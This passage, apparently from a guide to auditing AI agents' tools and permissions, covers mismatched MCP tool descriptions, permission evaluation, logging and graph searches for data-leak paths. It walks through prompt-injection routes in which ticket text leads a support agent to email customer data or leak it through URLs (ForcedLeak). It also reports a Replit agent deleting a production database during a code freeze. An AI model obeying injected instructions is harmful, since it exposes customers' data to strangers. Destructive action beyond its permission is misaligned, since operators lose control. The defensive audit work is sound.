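They treat a tool *T* as a pair (*D*, *C*). *D* is everything the model can see, namely the name, the argument schema and the written description, and *C* is the code. They then compare two aspects of the pair. Φ stands for the tool's functionality, meaning the job it does, and Ψ stands for its effects on its surroundings. Each has a claimed version, from the description, and an actual version, from the code. A tool is inconsistent when

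(Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) ∨ (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)

The sign ∨ means "or" and ⊈ means "is not contained in". A tool is therefore inconsistent if it does a different job from the one in its description, or if it has an effect that the description doesn't disclose. The job has to match exactly, so overstating or understating it counts as an error. For effects, only omissions count, so a description that lists a file change that never happens still passes this part of the test.

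The researchers divide mismatched functionality into four types, using a file-search tool as their example. The code may do more than described, such as searching cloud storage as well as the local disk. It may do less, such as leaving out a cloud search that the description mentions. It may do something else entirely, such as deleting the file. Or the description may be so vague ("process local files") that nobody can tell what it covers. Undisclosed effects come in three types: heavy use of resources, lasting changes to the system, and sending sensitive data elsewhere.

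To find such cases, Shi and colleagues built a program called DCIChecker. It never runs the server, so it would suit a read-only audit. It works in two stages:

1. It searches a server's source code for the four usual ways of registering a tool in Python and extracts each tool's name, schema, description and main function. From that function it follows calls to other functions in the same project, up to three levels deep, and gathers their code. It skips routine library functions but lists any sensitive operations, such as network requests or reading a stored key.
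2. It gives the description and the code to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asks two opposite questions. One prompt asks whether the two are consistent and the other asks whether they are inconsistent. If both prompts lead to the same label, including the same type of inconsistency, the program accepts it. If they don't, a third prompt asks the model to weigh both sets of reasons and decide.

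On 400 real tools that the researchers checked by hand, the first prompt alone found only 47% of the inconsistent ones. The second found all of them, but about one in five of the tools it flagged was actually consistent. Anyone who uses a language model to check tool descriptions can expect the wording of the question to affect the results this much.

With both prompts and the deciding step, 96.00% of the tools that DCIChecker flagged in this sample were truly inconsistent (its precision), and it flagged 97.46% of the inconsistent tools (its recall). That recall is too high for the full set, because the sample had 200 flagged tools and 200 passed ones, while the full set had about eight times as many passed tools as flagged ones. The researchers found eight errors among the flagged tools in the sample and five among the passed ones. At those rates, DCIChecker would have missed about 380 inconsistent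 tools among the 15,123 it passed in the full set and correctly flagged about 1,830, a recall of roughly 83%. This estimate is based on only five missed tools, so the true figure could be quite different.

The same sample favors DCIChecker in comparisons with other scanners. Nearly all of its 197 inconsistent tools were included because DCIChecker had flagged them. DCIChecker flagged 192 of the 197, while Agent Scan, which looks for threats and not for inaccurate descriptions in general, raised an alert of at least medium severity for 50. The comparison does still show that a clean result from a security scanner is weak evidence that the descriptions are true.

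Shi and colleagues then ran DCIChecker on 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. It flagged 1,907 tools, or 9.93%, but 2,170 of the tools had no description to check. Among the 17,030 with descriptions, it flagged 11.20%, and allowing for the cases it probably missed would raise the figure to about 13%. Of the servers, 775 (35%) had at least one flagged tool, and 183 (about 8%) accounted for 60% of the flagged tools.

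The most common type of mismatch, at 35.40% of cases, was a description that included functions the code lacked. Usually this only causes the agent to fail at a task, but it is dangerous when the missing function is a safeguard. According to one tool's description, a user had to approve every order before it reached a financial exchange, but the code submitted orders directly. An auditor who read only the description would have recorded a human approval step that didn't exist.

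Undisclosed effects were the main fault in 24.8% of cases, or a little under 3% of the tools with descriptions. One tool was described as converting PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside service. Another, described as only repeating a message, added a secret key from the server's environment to its reply. The researchers don't accuse the developers of malice, and note that such gaps can arise when someone changes the code and forgets to update the description.

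The study covers only public servers written in Python, so these rates may not apply to a company's own tools. The support company's auditor has seven tools to check and could read the code for all of them in a day or so. But the code may not show everything a tool does. The code for `delete_customer` might consist of one request to the customer database, which might erase the record, only hide it, or erase the customer's tickets too. To find out, the auditor would have to check how the database handles the request.

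### Changes after approval

An accurate description may be wrong a few months later, because the protocol allows a server to change its tools at any time. The attack that Schneider described depends on this. Most changes will not be malicious, but they can still make an audit out of date.

A simple defence against changed definitions is to store a hash of each tool's definition when the auditor approves it. A hash is a short string computed from data, and even a small change to the data gives a different string. Anyone can later request the list of tools again, recompute the hashes and compare them. If one differs, somebody should review the tool before the agent uses it again.

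The hash should cover everything in the definition that could affect the model or the harness, including the name, title, description, argument schema, result schema and annotations. Suppose the developer of `send_email` adds an optional argument for blind copies but leaves the description unchanged. The agent can now send customers' details to a hidden second recipient, and a hash of the description alone would not reveal the change.

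Harmless changes should not set off an alarm. Model Context Protocol recommends, but does not require, that servers return tools in the same order each time, so the auditor should hash each tool separately after putting its fields in a fixed order. The hash should leave out the page cursor and the freshness time, which belong to the reply rather than the tool. If a description includes today's date, its hash will change every day, and reviewers may soon stop looking at the alerts.

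A matching hash shows only that the tool's definition hasn't changed since it was approved. If the description was wrong then, it is still wrong. The hash also doesn't cover the tool's code. The developer of `send_email` could change its program to copy every message to another address without changing the definition. The hash would still match, and the model would go on using the tool as before. Shi and colleagues identify this kind of drift, in which the code changes but the description doesn't, as a common way for honest developers to end up with an inconsistent tool.

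For a local server, the operator can close part of this gap by hashing the program's files as well, or by pinning the exact versions of the package and all its dependencies. The configuration also needs checking, because a command that downloads the latest version at each start can run new code even if the configuration stays the same. If the local program forwards requests to an outside service, that service can still change without notice.

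When another company runs a remote server, the operator has no files to hash. The operator can ask for a contract term requiring notice of changes to the tool, and can compare records of what the tool did before and after a given date. The auditor should report only that the definition of `send_email`, for example, rather than the tool itself, has not changed since March.

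## Granted permissions, effective permissions and recorded use

Once the auditor has an accurate list of tools, the next question is which calls the agent's access rights would let succeed.

A granted permission is a right written into a credential, a token or an access policy. An effective permission is what a given request may do once all grants, denials, limits and conditions have been applied. An auditor who reads a single policy may overestimate or underestimate the effective permissions, because a limit set elsewhere may cancel a right the policy grants, and another policy may add a right it doesn't mention.

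### Where grants live

An API key is a long random string that a program sends with each request. An auditor can't tell from the string what the key allows. Only the service that issued the key has a record of its permissions, and some services give every key the full permissions of the account.

An OAuth token carries scopes, which are short names for rights, such as `tickets.read`. The service chooses the names and decides what they cover, so a scope called `customers.read` might allow searching for one customer's record or downloading all of them.

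A cloud role is a set of rights that a program takes on temporarily. Administrators write policies for the role and may also write them for the data it uses. A database account has its own grants, which might let it read one table and change another.

A single tool call can depend on several credentials. When the support agent calls `search_customers`, the harness might present an OAuth token to the MCP server, the server might use a cloud role to fetch a database password, and the database might then check the rights of the account that password belongs to. The call fails if the token, the role or the account is rejected. The auditor should trace each tool to the last credential in its chain, because that credential usually determines which records the tool returns.

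### How a policy engine reaches a decision

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, explains the logic of its policy engine in a draft edition for its European cloud (AWS, 2025). The engine refuses a request unless a policy allows it, and one explicit denial overrides any policies that allow it.

A policy can belong to the identity that makes the request or to the resource that the identity wants to use. Within one account, according to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, the engine adds together the rights from both kinds of policy. It then applies limits, which grant nothing themselves but cap what the grants can achieve. An administrator can set a limit on one identity, called a permissions boundary, and an organisation can set limits on all its accounts. A right must fall within every limit that applies. In simplified form:

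effective permissions = (identity grants ∪ resource grants) ∩ limit₁ ∩ limit₂ ∩ … − explicit denials

The sign ∪ joins two sets of rights, and ∩ keeps only the rights that both sets contain.

Suppose an administrator wants the support agent to issue refunds and adds that right to the service account's policy, but a company-wide limit blocks all payment actions. The account still can't issue refunds, even though its policy grants them. An auditor who read only that policy would record a right that the agent doesn't have.

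Removing a limit can give an account more rights even though its grants haven't changed, so an operator who watches for new grants should watch the limits too. The auditor may not be able to see limits set by organisation-wide policies, because AWS requires extra rights to view them. AWS advises users to ask their organisation's administrator whether such a policy is blocking a request.

The formula treats permissions as a fixed set, but many policies depend on conditions such as the time of day or the caller's network address. The same account might be allowed access from the company's network and denied it from anywhere else. An auditor therefore has to check a particular request and its circumstances, not just the account.

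AWS's rules for combining policies have exceptions. A permissions boundary limits what a resource's policy grants to a role, but not what it grants to one temporary session of that role, although an explicit denial would still block the session's request. Two nearly identical policies can therefore give different results. A grant to the identity is not enough to use an encryption key or take on a role, because the resource's own policy must allow it. AWS exempts an account's root user from the default refusal and applies separate logic to requests between accounts.

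An auditor can use the formula to spot a likely mistake in a policy, but querying the engine is safer when the answer matters.

### Rules in the harness

The harness may apply its own rules before a request reaches any cloud service, and different harnesses check their rules in different orders. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, first checks the rules that deny a call, then those that require a person's approval, then those that allow it. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the first matching rule applies, even if another rule is more specific. A rule that denies all AWS commands therefore blocks a harmless listing command that someone has explicitly allowed.

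The harness that Jin and colleagues built also checks denials first. It then goes through the host application's rules and applies the first one that matches, so an early rule that allows a call can override a later one that would refuse it. The harness also has a read-only mode, which blocks any tool without a read-only flag. If someone has wrongly given that flag to a tool that writes, the mode will let it through.

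A single settings file can control both which tools the harness offers and what they may do. In Claude Code, denying a whole tool removes it from the model's input, while denying particular commands leaves the tool available and blocks only the matching calls. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, on some setups, such as an individual account on an unmanaged machine, a user-installed add-on can approve a call that a deny rule refuses. An auditor of such a machine needs a list of its add-ons as well as its rules.

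A list of allowed tools often describes an agent's permissions too coarsely. In an example from *ToolFence* (2026), a model that is allowed to use `send_money` can put in any recipient. The support agent's `send_email` has the same problem, so the auditor should record "may send email to any address" rather than "may send email", which omits the part that a stranger would exploit. *ToolFence* addresses this by restricting the sensitive arguments. For the support agent, a rule might require the recipient to come from a particular field of the ticket that `read_ticket` returned, while leaving the model free to write the message.

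Instructions to the model do not limit the agent's permissions. A company may write "only email the customer who opened the ticket" in a file that the harness loads into the model's input. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite research that found no matching control in the harness for 84–96% of the security rules in such files. The model may well follow these rules most of the time, but without a matching control, no program stops it from breaking them.

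### Whose rights the agent uses

An agent can act with the rights of the person using it or with those of a service account. *Applying Anthropic Primitives at Large Enterprises* (2026) describes a company gateway that handles both. The caller may be an unattended program with its own identity, an engineer, or an end user who started the run from a chat. The gateway looks up the caller's groups and lists only the tools that those groups may use. It checks again when a call arrives, so it refuses the call if a model names a hidden tool. Administrators keep the mapping from groups to tools in a text file under version control, so an auditor can see every change in the file's history.

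*OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a proposed specification for agents' access to tools, takes a similar approach. Each tool declares the scopes it needs, and a server lists it only if the credential has those scopes and no other policy hides it. In such a system, nearly all the offered tools should be permitted. The support company set its two lists separately, so they can differ.

If the agent acts with the user's rights, an employee can't use it to get data that she couldn't get herself. But the auditor then has to determine the agent's effective permissions for each kind of user. The agent can do the most when an administrator runs it, and an instruction hidden in a ticket can make the agent do whatever the person who opens the ticket could do.

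When an agent runs under a service account, everyone who uses it gets the same rights through it. This is simpler to audit, but the account needs enough rights for the most demanding task and keeps them during all the others. A trainee at the support company who has no access to the customer database can ask the agent to search it, and the database's log will name the service account, not the trainee.

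### Asking without acting

Introspection is the usual way to check an OAuth token's permissions without using them. A program sends the token to the service that issued it, and the service replies with whether the token is still active and often with its scopes and expiry time. This is a good way to find out whether a token in an old configuration file still works. It doesn't show what each scope covers, or anything about the second credential that an MCP server may use.

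In Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, an auditor can use the command `kubectl auth can-i` to check whether an account may perform an action on a kind of object. The command returns "yes" or "no" without doing anything to the object. It checks only the access rules, so Kubernetes may still refuse a request after a "yes" because of further checks. A "no" can also mislead, because an account with no direct access to the customer database may be allowed to read a stored secret, which might be the database's password.

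The AWS policy simulator runs a similar check in more detail. According to AWS's *IAM policy testing with the IAM policy simulator*, the simulator evaluates a hypothetical request without sending a real one to any service. It returns "allowed" or "denied" and identifies any policy that allowed or explicitly denied the request. If a policy has conditions, the auditor has to supply the values they test, such as the caller's network address, and a wrong value can produce a wrong result.

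AWS warns that the simulator's results can differ from the live environment and recommends checking them against it. A read-only audit can do this only indirectly, by looking in the logs for past requests of the same kind. AWS's documentation is also inconsistent about what the simulator covers. A help page says the simulator does not support organisation-wide policies that have conditions, or requests between accounts, but the command reference says it does evaluate those conditions. The help page appears to be older, but an auditor who depends on such a condition should test the simulator on a policy whose effect is already known.

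An access analyser searches many policies for problems, so the auditor doesn't have to think of each question. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews* recommends running one on every agent's role to find unused rights and rights that exceed their intended scope. An analyser can cover every account daily, but it can't determine whether a recent change was expected or whether an agent's job still justifies its rights. AWS therefore also recommends regular human reviews, more often for agents that can change production data than for those that only look things up.

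### Rules inside the application

None of these methods covers rules in a tool's own code. The support company's database account can read every customer's record. The company may want `search_customers` to return only the customer who opened the ticket, but every search uses that account, so the server's code has to apply the rule. A policy simulator would return "allowed" whether or not anyone had written that code.

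In *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for fine-grained access control in public tools. They counted a tool as having it if the tool restricted results by document, row, field, user, role or client organisation. They did not count a key that gives access to the whole tool. They first used a language model, GPT-5.1, to judge from documentation whether each of 4,626 tools that retrieve information had such control.

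| Source of the tools | Tools that retrieve information | No fine-grained control documented |
|---|---|---|
| MCP servers | 1,938 | 1,265 (65.3%) |
| REST APIs (ordinary web services) | 1,695 | 976 (57.6%) |
| LlamaIndex (a library for building agents) | 993 | 359 (36.2%) |
| Total | 4,626 | 2,600 (56.2%) |

Developers may leave a control out of the documentation, so Zang and colleagues also had Claude Code inspect the source code of 735 such tools from the official plugins for Dify, a platform for building agents. In 560 of them (76.2%), it found no code that filtered the results by who was asking.

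Neither figure is the share of tools that leak data, because a plugin often just passes a request to another company's service, which may filter the results before replying. Both audits also used language models to do the sorting, so some labels are probably wrong. Still, an operator can't assume that a tool narrows the rights of its credential. Zang and colleagues conclude that, without code to do so, a tool's reach depends mainly on its credential and may include everything the credential can read.

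Application code can also restrict a tool more than its credential does. A refund tool might reject any amount over £100, although the payment account it uses has no such limit. To find these limits, the auditor has to read the code that runs between the tool call and the data, or ask the people who maintain it.

If the code does filter records, the auditor should check where the filter gets the value it matches on. Suppose `search_customers` takes a customer number as an argument and returns only that customer's record. The model supplies the number, so a misled model could supply somebody else's. The filter limits access only if the harness or the server takes the number from a source that the model can't change.

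### Comparing what is offered with what is permitted

The auditor can now put the support agent's two lists side by side.

| Tools | Offered to the model? | Permitted to the service account? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket`, `search_customers`, `fetch_url`, `send_email` | Yes | Yes | A call succeeds unless a guard stops it |
| `issue_refund` | Yes | No | The model can request a refund, but the payment system refuses it |
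| `delete_customer`, `export_customers` | No | Yes | The model can't request the action through this harness, but the account could carry it out |

The four tools in the first row are the agent's reachable tools, meaning the offered tools whose calls would succeed under the effective permissions. The access policies only partly determine what one of them, `fetch_url`, can retrieve. That depends mostly on which addresses the server's machine can contact, so the auditor also needs the network rules.

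The harness offers `issue_refund`, but the agent lacks the right to issue refunds. This does no direct harm, but it suggests that somebody made a mistake. A customer may receive a message promising a refund that the agent can't issue. An engineer who notices the errors may fix them by adding the missing right, and a stranger's ticket could then lead to a payment. The auditor should ask whether the company wants the agent to issue refunds. If it doesn't, the harness should stop offering the tool.

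The service account's rights to delete and export customers matter even though the model can't call `delete_customer` or `export_customers`. One edit to the harness's settings would make both tools reachable, and the database's administrators would have no occasion to object, because nothing on their side would have changed. Any other program that holds the service account's key can already delete or export customers, and so can anyone who steals the key. If the server doesn't check which client is calling, another agent that connects to it could use both tools today.

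The best remedy is to remove both rights from the account. If another program needs them, it should have its own account. The harness does not offer the two tools, and that restriction would then be a second barrier instead of the only one.

### A policy answer without a possible call

If the auditor queries a policy engine about whether the service account may delete a customer, it will return yes. The account has that permission, but the support agent cannot currently make the call through its harness, so the auditor would be wrong to record deletion as something the agent can do.

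In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) found a case like this in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. Its Plan mode removes the tool that runs shell commands. When tested in isolation, the policy rules can still return "ask" for a shell command, as though a person could approve it. But the harness looks for the tool before it checks the policy. Because the tool is missing, the command can't be approved or run.

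To avoid such errors, they started from outcomes instead of settings. They listed 599 outcomes, such as reading a credentials file or deleting a file outside the working folder. For 13 configurations of three coding agents, they then worked out who had to act for each outcome to happen. The participants could be the main model, other agents it starts, the human user or a second model that reviews requests. The evidence came from source code and from experiments in simulated environments with invented data.

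Two numbers summarise each configuration. If *X* is the full list of outcomes, *X_C* is the part that configuration *C* can bring about, and *m*(*x*) is the smallest number of participants who can together bring about outcome *x*, then

*v* = |*X_C*| / |*X*|  and  *m̄* = the average of *m*(*x*) over *X_C*

*v* is the share of outcomes that the configuration makes possible, and *m̄* is the average number of participants that a possible outcome requires. In the approval mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 597 of the 599 outcomes were possible. The model could bring about 318 of them alone and needed the user for the other 279. This gives *v* = 597/599 = 0.997 and *m̄* = (318 × 1 + 279 × 2)/597 = 1.467. In Codex's Full Access mode, the model could bring about all 599 outcomes alone, so *v* and *m̄* were both 1.

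The two modes allow almost the same outcomes, but 279 of them no longer need a second participant. An inventory of permissions should therefore record who has to approve each action as well as whether it is possible.

The names of modes were a poor guide to what an agent could do. OpenCode, another coding agent, also has a Plan mode, which stops its main agent from editing most files with the built-in editing tool. But it leaves the shell available, and a shell command can change a file too. OpenCode could bring about the same 537 outcomes in Plan mode as in the ordinary Build mode. In Gemini CLI, where planning does remove the shell, the number of possible outcomes fell from 552 to 76.

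These counts apply to particular versions of three products and weight trivial and serious outcomes equally. Chen and colleagues also note that they may have missed some ways to reach an outcome, so the true shares could be higher. The method counts a reviewer as a participant even if that person reads the requests carelessly. Chen and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that people accept most of the permission prompts they see.

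### What the logs record

Logs can help the auditor find out which permissions the agent uses. Many services record when an account last used a permission, and an analyser can compare this record with the account's policies. AWS does this with CloudTrail, its log of account activity, to list unused permissions. If the support company's account hasn't deleted a customer in a year, its permission to do so is a good candidate for removal.

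A permission may be necessary even if the log shows no use of it. For example, a 90-day log can miss a permission needed only for a report that the company produces every January. AWS makes a similar point about permissions that an agent will need for planned work, and leaves people to judge whether they are necessary.

Recorded use can also be misleading. If a nightly backup program shares the agent's service account, the log will show regular exports, and an auditor might conclude that the agent needs permission to export. The auditor should also check whether the service counts refused attempts as use, since the agent's failed refunds might otherwise look like successful ones.

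The harness's log helps separate these cases. It normally records the name and arguments of each tool call, while the database's log lists the requests from the service account. An export that appears in the database's log with no matching call in the harness's log deserves investigation, because either another program made the request or the agent has a route that the harness doesn't record.

Traces often lack the information an auditor needs most. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment that ran existing agent logs through a program that checks rules about the order of events. The logs rarely recorded approvals and never recorded times, so the program could do little more than flag risky kinds of action. It could not have checked, for example, that a person approved every refund before it went out.

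Shah and Kathrotia propose a fuller record that would include the time, the person or program responsible, the approval, how often the agent has used that approval, and the source of the text that entered the model's input. The harness would write this record to a store that the agent can't change. For `send_email`, an auditor would want at least the recipient, the ticket that the agent was working on and the name of anyone who approved the message. Such a log contains customers' details, so access to it needs its own limits. It also misses anything the agent does through a channel that the harness doesn't log, and their design doesn't solve this problem.

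### Tool use across many agents

A model provider can see tool calls from thousands of customers at once. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its public API. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible.

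Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to make these judgements from the text around each call. When people checked a sample, they found that Claude sometimes labelled calls as having human involvement when there was none, so Anthropic treats the figures for human involvement as upper bounds. But some customers may have safeguards that don't appear in the text. Anthropic also couldn't tell real work from tests, or reliably link separate calls into sessions, so the data can't show what an agent did over a whole task.

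An auditor can infer little about any one agent from the averages. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where agents may edit the same files repeatedly, and a sample of calls gives more weight to agents that make many of them. Even 0.8% of this sample is about 8,000 irreversible actions. Anthropic gives emailing a customer as an example of an irreversible action, and the support agent does that every day.

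Human involvement was also lower for harder work, at 67% for the most complex tasks compared with 87% for the simplest. To find out how often people supervise a particular agent, an operator needs that agent's own logs.

### What a clean sample can establish

If the support company's auditor examines 3,000 tool calls chosen at random from the log and finds no misuse, how common could misuse still be?

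Let *p* be the true share of calls that involve misuse. If the calls are independent, the chance that a sample of *n* calls contains no misuse is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. For 3,000 calls, the bound is 3/3,000, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate of misuse in the period was no more than about 0.1%. If the agent makes 10,000 calls a day, there could still be up to about ten cases of misuse every day.

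The bound also assumes that the auditor recognises every misuse they review. If the auditor notices only half the cases, the bound doubles to 0.2%. Calls from the same session aren't independent, because one bad ticket can affect everything that follows it. In the extreme case where each session is either entirely clean or entirely bad, 3,000 calls from 150 sessions count as only 150 observations, and the bound rises to 3/150 = 2%.

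An attacker is a more serious problem, because the rule describes only the tickets that people happened to send. Suppose a hidden instruction misleads the agent every time and has caused one call in 10,000 so far. A random sample of 3,000 calls would miss it with a probability of 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%. If nobody has sent the instruction yet, even a complete review of the log would not reveal it. An attacker who discovers the wording can then put it in every ticket they send, and it will work each time, even though the auditor's figure of 0.1% was correct for the period it covered.

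## Reachable effects: what tools can do in combination

The support agent has four reachable tools, all of which a help desk needs: it can read tickets, look up customers, open web pages and send email. By combining two of them, the agent can look up a customer's details and email them outside the company. No single line in the list of permissions covers that outcome.

An auditor can look for such outcomes on paper by drawing the agent as a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by arrows (edges), and following the arrows from anything a stranger can write.

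### Drawing the graph

The graph has four kinds of node: inputs, such as the text of a ticket; data stores, such as the customer database; tools; and outside destinations, such as a stranger's mailbox. An edge means that the reachable tools let information pass from one node to the other. The auditor draws an edge:

- from an input or data store to each tool that reads it
- from a tool to each data store or destination that it can write to
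- from a tool that returns text to each tool with an argument that the model fills in

The last kind of edge represents the language model. Whatever a tool returns goes into the model's input, and the model may then copy it into a later call or follow an instruction in it.

| Tool | What it reads | What the model fills in | Where it can send information |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | Tickets, which anyone can write | Ticket number | Nowhere outside |
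| `search_customers` | The customer database | Search term | Nowhere outside |
| `fetch_url` | A web page, which its owner can write | Web address | The server at that address |
| `send_email` | Nothing | Recipient and message | Any mailbox |

`fetch_url` belongs on both sides of the graph, since it can bring in a stranger's text as well as carry data out.

A reachable effect is a path through this graph that starts at an input an outsider can write and ends at a harmful outcome. The operator has to decide which outcomes are harmful. For the support company, one harmful outcome is a customer's details reaching anyone except that customer and the staff.

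A path from the ticket to a mailbox is a leak only if it also picks up sensitive data on the way. *Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening* (Shukla, Bellov and colleagues, 2026) defines a leakage path as a sequence of steps from a sensitive source, such as stored credentials, to an output. It labels each step with the kinds of sensitive data the step could carry. The auditor of the support agent can do the same with two labels, "outsider" for text that a stranger could have written and "customer" for customers' details.

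### Searching the graph

The search then goes as follows:

1. Take the list of reachable tools and fill in a row for each one, as in the table above, from its code if possible.
2. Label every input and data store. One store may need both labels, for instance if customers can type anything they like into the name field of their own records.
3. Draw the edges.
4. Pass the labels along the edges, so that each node takes on the labels of every node with an edge to it. Repeat until no node gains a label.
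5. List the outside destinations that have both labels, along with any other harmful outcomes that an "outsider" label has reached, and trace a path back from each.
6. Note the guards on each path.
7. Remove one tool or narrow one permission, then search again to see which paths are left.

If λ(*v*) is the set of labels on node *v*, and *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on are the nodes with an edge to *v*, step 4 repeats this update:

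λ(*v*) ← λ(*v*) ∪ λ(*u*₁) ∪ λ(*u*₂) ∪ …

The search always ends because it only adds labels, and the number of labels is finite. It is also fast, because an agent with 300 tools has at most about 90,000 edges between different tools. Listing the possible sequences of calls instead would be impractical, since the same agent has more than two trillion sequences of five calls.

Step 6 leaves guarded paths in the results. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) represents each guard as a node between the agent and the tool, so a path to an email tool might pass through a human approval. The auditor can then see which outcomes depend on a single person's approval, but can't tell whether that person would notice a bad request.

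### The three-part rule

As a shortcut, many auditors will check whether an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against giving an agent all three. He argues that an attacker can easily trick such an agent into sending the private data out.

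The rule follows from the graph. Everything a single agent's tools return ends up in the same model input, so both labels spread to every tool with an argument the model fills in. If one of those tools can send information outside, there is a path. An auditor who finds all three parts therefore knows that the search will find at least one path, but not which paths exist or which change would close them.

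A single server can supply all three parts. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public issues filed by strangers, read private code repositories and create pull requests (proposed changes to code) that exposed what it had read. Snyk's Agent Scan searches for such combinations, which Snyk calls "toxic flows". An inaccurate tool description could hide a flow from the scanner or suggest one that doesn't exist.

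The third part of the rule is easy to underestimate, because data can leave without an outbound tool. Willison points out that loading an image or showing a link that the user clicks can be enough. If the support staff's chat window loads images automatically, the model could write an image address that contains a customer's phone number, and the window would send the number to whoever owns the address.

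Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* describes a case much like this, called ForcedLeak. Malicious instructions entered a Salesforce customer record through a public web form. When an employee asked Salesforce's agent to process the record, the agent looked up sensitive records and sent them out in an image URL. Checking the URL against Salesforce's list of approved sites did not stop the request, because the image's domain was still on the list.

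The rule covers only data theft. A ticket might lead the support agent to email a fake invoice to another company from the support company's address. This requires untrusted text and `send_email`, but no private data. A fraudulent refund would not require private data either, if the agent were given permission to issue refunds. The graph covers these cases as long as the operator has listed the outcomes as harmful.

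An agent can cause harm without any outsider's involvement. Help Net Security also describes how a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. To cover such accidents, the auditor can run the same search from every input, including staff requests.

### Two paths out of the support company

With the customer database as the only store of sensitive data, the search finds two paths by which that data can leave the support company:

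- ticket text → `read_ticket` → `search_customers` → `fetch_url` → a stranger's web server
- ticket text → `read_ticket` → `search_customers` → `send_email` → a stranger's mailbox

In each case the ticket asks the agent to look up another customer. On the first path, the agent then requests a page whose address contains the customer's details, and the site's owner reads them in the server's log. On the second, the agent emails the details.

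The table shows how some changes the company might consider would affect each path. A path counts as closed if the attacker can no longer use it to get another customer's details.

| Change | Path through `fetch_url` | Path through `send_email` |
|---|---|---|
| None | Open | Open |
| Remove `fetch_url` | Closed | Open |
| Allow email only to the ticket's author | Open | Open if the attacker is the author |
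| Make both of these changes | Closed | Open if the attacker is the author |
| Limit the search to the author's own record | Closed | Closed |

Limiting email to the ticket's author would defeat only some attacks. If an honest customer pasted a fraudster's message into a ticket, any details the agent sent would go to the customer instead of the fraudster. But anyone can open a ticket, so an attacker could write one personally and receive the details in the reply.

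Limiting the search works better because it takes effect before the two paths divide. The attacker can still mislead the agent and receive an email, but the email will contain only the attacker's own record. As with any such filter, the server has to get the author's identity from the ticket system, not the model.

The limit also depends on knowing who the author is. If the support form doesn't verify email addresses, an attacker can enter a victim's address, and the "author's own record" will be the victim's. If email is limited to the author, the reply goes to the victim, but the attacker could still collect the details through `fetch_url`. A company that can't verify authors therefore needs to limit both search and email and remove `fetch_url`.

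### Vendor counts of risky combinations

Two security companies have published counts of how often MCP servers combine dangerous abilities. Both sell products in this area, so their figures warrant extra caution.

Noma Security checked hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills for eight kinds of risky capability. According to Help Net Security, half of the servers that could communicate externally also took in untrusted input and had access to sensitive data. An agent that used all the tools of one such server would meet Willison's three conditions without any other tools. The share among all the servers is probably lower, because the figure covers only those that could communicate externally.

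Reco examined 500 publicly available MCP servers. Infosecurity Magazine reports that half could run shell commands directly, more than 80% could read or write local files, and about three-quarters could make outbound network calls. Reco also found that 62% combined all three abilities in a single package. This combination differs from Willison's because it leaves out untrusted input and adds the ability to run commands.

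The 62% doesn't fit the other figures. If only half of the servers can run commands, at most half can run commands and do two other things. Reco may have included indirect ways of running commands in the 62%, or it may have counted something other than the 500 servers. The magazine describes the 62% as a share of "agents" but gives the other figures for servers. An operator should not quote the 62% as a rate for agents or servers.

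Even accurate counts of this kind would describe servers rather than deployed agents, whose harness or credentials may prevent them from using the combination. The counts also leave out agents that get customer data from one server and email from another, as many do.

### What the drawing decides in advance

The search is mechanical, but people choose what goes into the graph, and their choices can make the number of paths too high or too low.

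Overcounting comes mainly from assuming that anything the model has read can influence any argument it writes. If `search_customers` returned only "found" or "not found", the graph would still have an edge from it to `send_email`, although an attacker would learn only whether somebody was a customer. Wang and colleagues make the same assumption deliberately, because nobody can tell from source code what a model will do at any particular moment. For the same reason, a path in the graph doesn't show that the model would obey an injected instruction.

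Code inside the tools can also block a path that looks open from outside. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) gives an example of three tools that all run a command. The first runs whatever the model supplies, the second replaces the model's text with a fixed command, and the third checks the text against a list of allowed commands. An auditor who worked only from the tools' names would give all three the same edges.

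Cui then searched the source code of 67 agent projects and found 23,866 operations that might be dangerous, such as running a command or contacting another machine. The analysis traced a route from an input source to the operation in only 41% of cases, and such a route doesn't prove there is a weakness. In a separate pilot group, Cui reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure, and guards prevented the other 20 from qualifying as vulnerabilities under the conditions tested. One in 22 can't be taken as the rate for all the projects, but the result suggests that many paths that look dangerous aren't vulnerabilities.

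Undercounting is more dangerous, because auditors have no reason to check a path that is missing from the graph. Incomplete labels can cause it. The two paths above are based on the assumption that only the customer database is sensitive, but tickets also contain private details, and the model chooses the ticket number. A malicious ticket could contain instructions to open another customer's ticket and email its contents, and the limit on `search_customers` would not prevent this. If the auditor also gives tickets the "customer" label, the search finds these paths.

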